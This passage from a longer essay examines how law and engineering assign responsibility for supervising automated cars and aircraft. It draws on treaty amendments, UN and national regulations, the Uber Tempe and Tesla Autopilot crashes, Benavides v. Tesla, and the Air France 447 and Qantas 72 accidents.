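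The second change dealt with vehicles that need no such person. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), submitted by eight governments including France, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland, proposes and explains a new Article 34bis. The article covers automated driving systems, which use hardware and software to exercise sustained "dynamic control" of a vehicle. Dynamic control includes steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning maneuvers.

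The Global Forum adopted the text in September 2020, and the United Nations circulated it in January 2021. Under the Vienna convention, an amendment passes unless at least a third of the parties object within 12 months. Fewer than a third objected, so Article 34bis entered into force on July 14, 2022.

Under the new article, a vehicle counts as meeting the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with the law. The system must meet domestic technical rules for vehicles, any applicable international ones, and domestic legislation on the system's operation. According to UNECE, no country has to accept automated driving on its territory just because another country allows it. A car that may legally drive itself in one country may therefore need a human driver in another.

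### What "deemed" settles

A deeming clause requires courts and officials to treat a condition as met, whether or not it is. Article 34bis therefore removes a single objection to automated driving, the absence of a driver, without making the software, the passenger, a remote worker or the manufacturer a driver. It does so only while the system is in use. If the system switches off while the vehicle is moving, the vehicle needs a driver again.

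The drafters chose this ambiguity on purpose because of the Geneva convention. Amending that convention requires the active consent of two-thirds of its parties, at least 66 of the 99 it had in 2020, and no proposed amendment has ever succeeded. If governments had amended the Vienna convention on the ground that it prohibited driverless cars, nearly identical words in the Geneva convention would still have seemed to prohibit them. A country bound by both could have ended up arguing that a car had a driver under one treaty but not the other. Smith explains that the word "deemed" let one government hold that the amendment changed the law and another that it only confirmed it.

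The British government took the second view. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* called the change "merely clarificatory" for the United Kingdom, because both conventions were already flexible enough. The memorandum added that the Geneva convention's parties weren't pressing to change it. The Geneva convention's driver rule therefore still reads as it did in 1949, and the United States relies on interpretation alone. Among countries that have joined both conventions, some regard the Geneva convention as replaced, while others think it still governs their dealings with countries that joined only that one.

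Article 34bis also leaves each country to decide how safe the system must be, who pays for a crash, who is prosecuted when the car runs a red light, and who helps an injured passenger. It addresses the rule that a vehicle must have a driver but doesn't mention the separate rule that a driver must be able to control it. The amendment permits driverless cars but doesn't require countries to allow them, and a country that does can set its own conditions, such as having a person on board.

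### From the seat to the manufacturer

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* created a European Union approval procedure for fully automated vehicles in 2022. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions with largely the same technical content.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two regulations. The UN Regulation is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. It will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognize each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

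The binding version isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect about a month after the vote. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, calls it a draft and gives governments six months to object. It fails if more than one-fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

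A human driver makes most decisions on the road, and others judge those decisions afterward, if at all. With an automated vehicle, engineers make many of them in advance, as Smith observed in 2013. The UN rules place oversight at this engineering stage, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes five parts of that oversight in the draft rules.

The manufacturer must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. The manufacturer must then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. It must define those conditions specifically, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting.

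The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. A simulation counts only if the manufacturer can show its results are credible, and the authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record safety data, so that investigators don't have to rely only on the company's account.

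Under the rules, some systems can ask a "fallback user" in the vehicle to resume driving, while others never need one, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Before handing over control, the system must check that the user is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. This is close to Bainbridge's rule that a process that can fail within seconds needs an automatic response. If the automatic stop works, a user too sleepy to respond should delay the journey rather than cause a crash.

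Regulators take on a demanding job when there is no driver. The draft's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but it sets no numerical measure of performance. It provides, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". An official therefore has to assess a long argument from the company seeking approval, supported mostly by the company's own evidence. The official has far more time than a driver and can ask for more evidence, but a weak review could let the same fault into every vehicle of that type.

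Mutual recognition concentrates the responsibility further. When governments reviewed the draft, Switzerland asked whether certain powers the draft gives approval authorities would also belong to a country receiving vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that the provision covered only the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car may therefore drive in a country whose regulator never examined the car's safety case, although that country's traffic law still applies.

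The European automotive suppliers' association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Some of the required data may be useless, but if too little is recorded, investigators will have to depend on the company they are investigating. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA supports the rules and describes them as a beginning.

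The shift is less complete in the United States. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though regulators and companies may use it as a benchmark. The US regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) on how the draft might conflict with existing American standards.

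### Britain's user-in-charge and Germany's technical supervisor

Britain and Germany have both passed laws that settle some of what Article 34bis leaves open. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. Authorized vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorized self-driving entity, must take responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the standard, and it commits an offense if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information.

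Some authorized vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", a person who sits within reach of the controls but isn't driving. While the system drives, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle behaves. The immunity ends if the system asks the person to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. The user-in-charge also keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance. Vehicles that need nobody on board must have a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

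Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. The law requires a human "technical supervisor", who can work from a control center. When the vehicle can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane it could pass only by crossing a solid line, it can propose a maneuver for the supervisor to approve. The supervisor can also shut the system down. No one has to watch each vehicle continuously, because the vehicle must be able to recognize its limits and stop safely.

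| Arrangement | Where the person is | What the person does | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| British user-in-charge | In the vehicle, within reach of the controls | Takes over when the system asks | The authorized company, until a handover |
| British licensed operator | Outside the vehicle | Detects and responds to problems during journeys | The authorized company, while the operator answers for its own duties |
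| German technical supervisor | Usually at a control center | Approves proposed maneuvers or shuts the system down | The vehicle's keeper compensates victims, while the manufacturer and supervisor answer for their own duties |

The German supervisor is much like the worker in Smith's example, and the statute avoids the puzzle by giving the supervisor a separate title and a list of duties. The work also suits a person better than watching for a rare failure, because a stopped vehicle can wait while someone studies the camera images. But the supervisor mostly hears about problems that the vehicle has detected. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow with high confidence, it won't request help, and the supervisor won't learn of the error until too late.

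The British act deals with blame more directly. It excuses a user-in-charge who is reading when the car runs a red light and directs regulators to the company, so that person should not become a moral crumple zone. The protection is weakest around a handover, when investigators will have to establish whether the request to take over was clear and early enough. American regulators have proposed a similar move toward company responsibility for drones.

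### A stopped truck with nobody aboard

After a country has settled who counts as the driver, many smaller rules still assume that somebody is on board. By June 2026, expert groups at the UN had submitted 92 proposals to adapt 88 vehicle regulations to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US regulator, NHTSA, examined 81 of its safety standards for the same reason, as its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes.

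Such a detail can affect a whole business. In the United States, section 392.22 of the federal motor carrier regulations requires the driver of a truck stopped on or beside a highway to switch on its hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the driver places them about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. The rule doesn't expressly require a human on board while the truck is moving. But a driverless truck can't put out the triangles itself, so somebody has to reach it within ten minutes wherever it stops.

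In January 2023, Waymo and Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for an exemption that would let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles. The law allows an exemption only if it is likely to be at least as safe as the rule. A beacon works immediately and spares a driver the walk along the shoulder, but a triangle placed 200 feet back might warn traffic before the truck comes into view around a bend. In December 2024 the agency refused, finding that the companies hadn't shown equivalent safety. Aurora challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court the following month.

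Without waiting for the result, Aurora announced in May 2025 that it had begun driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston, which Texas law allowed. The triangle rule didn't prevent the launch, because it applies only once a truck has stopped at the roadside. In October 2025 the agency granted Aurora a temporary, conditional waiver to use the beacons, but the rule didn't change for other companies.

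Later in May 2025, Aurora moved an observer into the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the manufacturer of its trucks. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said PACCAR had asked for this because of prototype parts in the truck, and that the observer would not drive. No state or federal regulator had ordered it. An observer could also have put out the triangles after a breakdown, and people following the dispute could easily have mistaken that for the reason a human had returned to the cab.

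The law required a roadside task, the manufacturer requested a person, and Aurora's software was supposed to do all the driving. If the truck had crashed, the public might reasonably have assumed that the observer was in control, because the observer was in the driver's seat.

Regulators can also remove such obstacles by exempting particular vehicles. *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list kept by the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), includes a temporary exemption for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from parts of the federal vehicle standards. An exemption lets the regulator set conditions and observe the results before changing the rule for everyone, but it can also make a company's right to operate depend on repeated renewals.

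### Local rules that keep someone at the wheel

State and city rules can require a person even where no treaty or federal regulation does. The clearest example is New York's rule that drivers keep one hand on the wheel, which was still in force in late 2026. Smith pointed out in 2013 that the rule doesn't require the driver to steer. A person could therefore obey it by resting a hand on a wheel that the software was turning. At that time the District of Columbia went further and required drivers to give driving their "full time and attention", which describes what a supervisor is supposed to do.

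New York's pending Take the Wheel Act and the Minneapolis proposal would go beyond the one-hand rule by requiring a driver behind the wheel of a robotaxi. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024, arguing that the state's motor vehicle department could already regulate the trucks.

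Unlike the old driver rule, these proposals deliberately require a person even though software can drive. A law meant to make the roads safer, and not only to protect jobs, would also need to limit how long one person watches and require the company to check that the person is alert and report how often drivers intervene and whether they were right to.

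## The driver who must watch a car that drives itself

The legal difference between driver assistance and automated driving is who has to watch the road. American regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but its driver has to watch the road at all times and step in when needed, without being prompted. A Level 3 system watches the road itself and can ask the person to take over. A Level 4 system handles problems without a person's help, within the conditions it was designed for. Waymo classifies its robotaxis as Level 4, according to an account of a Waymo crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

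On a clear highway, a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may drive equally well for hours. If the Level 2 car then crashes, its customer was legally the driver the whole time. No US official tests a car to assign its level. The level depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the person, so the manufacturer largely decides whether the customer is legally the driver.

A company has several reasons to prefer Level 2. It doesn't have to show that the car can drive safely without supervision, and it avoids the permits that states such as California require for driverless cars. The customer still pays traffic fines and bears much of the liability for crashes. The company can also sell software that isn't good enough to work alone. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged in April 2026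 that millions of its cars lack the computers and cameras for unsupervised driving. Many owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability. These incentives don't prove that any company chose Level 2 to escape responsibility, since a system that misses hazards needs a supervisor.

Tesla now has both cars that a driver must supervise and cars that carry only passengers. On September 3, 2026, it put a few of the latter, called Cybercabs, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla therefore can't blame a passenger for failing to brake if a Cybercab runs a red light.

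### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat of a test vehicle in Tempe, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. She was an employee whose job was to watch the car. About 19 minutes into the trip, it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

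| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar (laser ranging) and classified her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any emergency response |
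| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software's designers also hadn't accounted for jaywalking pedestrians.

Uber had restricted two kinds of emergency braking that might have helped. Its setup switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency brake whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber's software also held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because its engineers worried about false alarms. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. KQED reported the disabled emergency braking in 2018,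 when investigators published their preliminary findings.

Uber relied on Vasquez to do the rest. According to Connecticut Public (2018), she told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display and had used neither of her phones before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her personal phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up again with about a second left, and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

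Monitoring the car's display was part of the driver's job. Until late 2017, Uber put two operators in each car so that one could watch the road while the other handled the computer. It then removed the second operator and left both tasks to one person. Supervisors could check recordings from a camera that faced the driver, but they rarely did.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It also criticized Arizona's oversight of testing.

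Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits this case, because it describes an operator with little control. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She was therefore at fault in a way that the technicians who ran the Therac-25 were not.

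The term better describes who was punished. Uber had removed a colleague, restricted the brakes and seldom checked whether its drivers were watching, but no prosecutor charged it. An operator without a phone might have saved Herzberg that night. But given what experiments show about watching for rare errors over long periods, some operator was likely to miss something eventually, and Uber had left little else to prevent a death when that happened.

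### What investigators found in 956 Autopilot crashes

Tesla's customers do much the same job as Vasquez, without her training. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups.

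| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the Tesla left the roadway | 111 |

The 211 frontal collisions killed 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could estimate for 109 of them how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. That time was at least five seconds in 59 collisions, including 19 where it was at least ten, and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

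These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. At the time, Autopilot checked attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking elsewhere. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and called Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers it compared.

Drivers could also disengage Autopilot's steering by accident. If a Tesla driver turned the wheel hard enough to override Autopilot, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control kept the car moving. Investigators studied 55 crashes involving such overrides in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed within five seconds of the override. Competing systems that NHTSA tested suspended their steering while the driver made a correction and then resumed it. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving,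 even though Autopilot relies on them to do so.

The investigation shows how supervision failed in these crashes. It can't show how often supervision fails, because investigators examined only collisions, not cases where a driver noticed a stopped fire engine and braked in time.

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It promised stronger controls on when drivers could use Autopilot, better warnings, and displays that showed more clearly which functions were on.

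NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Michigan Public (2024) reported that investigators wrote to Tesla the next month that they couldn't find a difference between the attention warnings before and after the update. They also asked which Tesla employees evaluated human behavior, what their qualifications were and whether their jobs still existed.

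NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated the software in nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars by January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether their drivers now watch the road.

Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires a driver's supervision. In a December letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked whether cars that may have broken traffic laws while using the system had adequately warned their drivers. In 2026 the agency stepped up a separate inquiry into how the system performs in poor visibility. That inquiry covers more than 3 million cars and follows nine incidents, one fatal, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

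### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide the blame between a driver who wasn't looking and the company whose system was steering his car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

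The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded a warning nor used its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, while McGee was looking at the floor, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers about 150 feet in that time, too short a distance to stop in even if the driver sees the alert at once.

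McGee admitted nearly everything Tesla needed. He told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking. He agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that he knew it was his job to react to a stop sign. But he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The order also shows that Tesla's system recorded 23 "strikeouts" in McGee's three months of ownership, in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal trip. The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them turn it on on roads like Card Sound Road.

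The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on such roads, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts recommended, and that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. It blamed McGee alone. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Mary Cummings, helped Tesla's case when she conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot.

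In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla (Claims Journal, 2026). The verdict totaled $329 million, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Tesla owed its 33 percent share of the $129 million in compensation, a little over $42 million, plus all $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

The punitive damages matter more to a manufacturer's incentives than the division of fault does. With compensation alone, Tesla would have avoided 67 cents of every dollar because a driver was also legally responsible, slightly more than in the hypothetical example that illustrated the moral crumple zone. But the punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. In its motion, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cut its share of the compensation to $23 million and limit punitive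 damages to the same amount, for a total of at most $46 million.

Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) want the court to vacate the whole verdict. According to NetChoice, a technology trade group that joined their brief, they argue that the verdict holds a 2019 car to later standards. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

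According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the case raises an old question of product law about how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. Tesla's records make the question harder for the company. Its system had detected McGee looking away 23 times, while a maker of ordinary cars wouldn't know that a particular customer kept doing so. Tesla had also run a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

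State legislatures could settle the matter differently. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reported that the bill died in committee in March 2026 but that its sponsor can refile it.

### Monitoring the monitor

A steering-wheel sensor enforces roughly what New York's one-hand rule requires, and it shares the rule's weakness because it can detect a hand but not where the driver is looking. A camera pointed at the driver's face does better, since it can detect someone looking down at a phone. But a driver can cover the camera, which was one of the problems NHTSA raised after the recall.

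A driver can face the road without paying attention to it. Cummings told Fortune (2024) that the brain has little left to do once a system takes over the steering, and that a driver can be "a million miles away" with both eyes on the road. She said no monitoring technology can force someone to pay attention. Research supports her view, though she was also a paid critic of Tesla's design in the Benavides case. Monitoring can still be useful. The sensors in McGee's car had picked up plenty of evidence that he was inattentive, and a rule that withdrew Autopilot for a week after several strikeouts would not have required better ones.

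A driver who notices the problem still has to act. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments in 2019 and found that people took a little under three seconds, on average, to take over from an automated system. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. In most of these experiments, the car told the driver to take over. A Level 2 system that fails to recognize a stopped truck may give no warning, so its driver needs extra time to realize that the car isn't going to brake. Of the 109 Autopilot collisions that NHTSA timed, 50 left an attentive driver less than five seconds to react. An attentive driver might have managed to brake in many of those cases, but one who had to look up first would have had almost no time to spare.

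Because of these delays, an alert less than two seconds before impact, like the one McGee's car displayed when Autopilot shut itself off, usually comes too late. A warning about inattention can come long before any hazard, which gives the driver time to respond. A manufacturer that wants the driver to be a real safeguard therefore has to keep that driver attentive during all the uneventful miles, and people are very bad at staying attentive when little happens.

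### The case for supervised driving

Manufacturers reply that they tell drivers all this. Tesla drivers had to enable automatic steering on a touchscreen while parked before they could first use it, and the car repeated the instruction to keep both hands on the wheel each time they switched the feature on. Tesla also argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If courts punish a company for those few, it may withdraw features that save lives. People dropped their phones and ran stop signs long before Autopilot existed, and other drivers have run the stop sign on Card Sound Road without it.

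The argument about warnings is the weaker of the two. NHTSA's investigators found many crashes in which the car had given every required warning, and experiments suggest that instructions don't prevent automation bias. The argument about overall safety could be right. A system that never tires might prevent enough routine crashes to outweigh those caused by inattentive supervisors, even if each of those crashes looks appalling on its own.

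So far there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A 2024 study of Nissan and BMW cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found little sign that it did. Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, and it works whether or not the car is steering itself, so drivers don't need partial automation to benefit from it.

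Tesla publishes how far its cars travel between crashes with Autopilot on and off, but it generally counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, for example when a car has no cellular connection or the impact breaks its antenna. The comparison is also skewed because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where all cars crash less often per mile, so a system that made no difference would still appear to make driving safer.

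A fair test would compare similar drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with the system on and off. It would count minor crashes and include any that happened within, say, 30 seconds after the system disengaged, so that a crash following a last-moment handover wasn't counted as manual driving. Researchers would also need to know how often drivers stepped in and whether they were right to. Tesla's recall created a natural experiment, because two million cars received new attention controls over a short period. If those controls worked, crashes involving visible hazards should have fallen in updated cars before they fell in cars still waiting for the update.

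Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on. The federal records were redacted, which limits what the public can learn about why neither the driver nor the car stopped.

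## The pilot in command and the second pilot

Airline pilots supervise automation with far more help than a Tesla driver gets. The autopilot flies most of a long flight while two trained pilots monitor it and each other. This arrangement comes from two separate sets of rules. One makes a single person answerable for the flight, and the other sets how many pilots must be on board.

### Who has the final say

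In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report of the deviation if the agency asks for one.

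The international rule is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the rules of the air adopted by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. It also gives the pilot in command final authority, and it allows departures from the rules only when they are "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". It holds that pilot responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers a captain who lets either the copilot or the autopilot fly. Aviation therefore avoided the argument that arose on the roads because the Geneva road convention defined a driver as someone in "actual physical control".

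The pilot's responsibility comes with the power to refuse to take off, divert to another airport or disregard a controller's instruction in an emergency. But neither rule sets the number of pilots a flight needs, and a person flying alone in a small propeller plane is as much the pilot in command as the captain of an airliner.

Aircraft certification and operating rules both set a minimum crew. When a regulator certifies an aircraft type, it sets the smallest crew that can fly the aircraft safely, based on workload and whether each person can reach the controls they need. Operating rules can then require more people for certain kinds of flight. US airline flights must have at least two pilots. European rules require two for commercial flights in any turbojet or in an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment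 for eMCOs and SiPOs*. One reason is that a crash of a large aircraft kills more people.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, so two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and when the computers received inconsistent speeds, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The aircraft was still cruising normally at about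 35,000 feet. The copilots mainly had to keep its pitch and power steady until the speed readings came back, which took about a minute at most.

The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up instead, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. A stall warning sounded briefly. When his colleague noticed the climb and told him to go back down, he eased the nose down, but the aircraft kept climbing. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying kept pulling back, and the aircraft stalled near 38,000 feet.

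The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling fast. The stall warning stopped at almost the same moment, because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. Later, when the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. The crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

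The BEA found that the copilots had never practiced flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. It also thought the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, may have encouraged the nose-up inputs as it disappeared and reappeared. Elish uses this accident as her other main case of a moral crumple zone. The label fits less well here than at Three Mile Island, because the copilots had full control of a flyable aircraft and one of them stalled it. But his airline had put him in a job where he almost never flew by hand at that altitude, and Bainbridge had described the resulting loss of skill 26 years earlier.

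Having a second pilot didn't save this flight. The A330's two sidesticks don't move together, so the other copilot couldn't feel how hard his colleague was pulling. He noticed the climb, and a more forceful correction in the first 45 seconds would probably have saved the flight. After that, the same instruments confused both men, and a third pilot, returning from his rest, had to interpret them while the aircraft fell.

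### Qantas 72

Eight months earlier, on October 7, 2008, another A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) 2011 report, one of the three units that supply flight data began sending false values in short spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took over by hand. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to the spikes as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed its nose down.

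The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft didn't respond at first. He regained control after it had dropped 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, the computers made the aircraft drop again. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

Meanwhile, the pilots were getting stall and overspeed warnings, which can't both be true. They didn't know why the aircraft had dived or whether it would dive again. They declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, landing about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB traced the dives to a flaw in the software, which could filter out a single false spike but not several that came 1.2 seconds apart. It knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft.

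A pilot trained always to obey a stall warning would have been right to do so on Air France 447 but wrong on Qantas 72, where the crew had to work out which instruments to believe. People who want a human in the cockpit have this sort of judgment in mind. But the Qantas crew couldn't prevent the dives, and most of the injuries happened within seconds, before anyone could have acted.

As with the Autopilot crashes, these two flights can't show how often supervision works, because a crew that corrects an autopilot leaves little trace unless somebody reports it.

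### What airlines put around their pilots

Airlines and regulators have spent decades building support for pilots. Before an airline will hire them, pilots pass medical examinations and complete hundreds of hours of training, and US airlines generally require 1,500 flight hours. They then return to a simulator, often every six months, where an examiner tests them on engine failures and other emergencies they may never face in service. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for operators who rarely take over. After the Air France 447 crash, the FAA required US airlines to add full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed to this training.

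The two pilots also divide the work. One flies, and the other handles the radio and checks what the first is doing. Airlines train both to speak up, and captains to listen, because in earlier crashes copilots had stayed silent while the captain made a fatal mistake.

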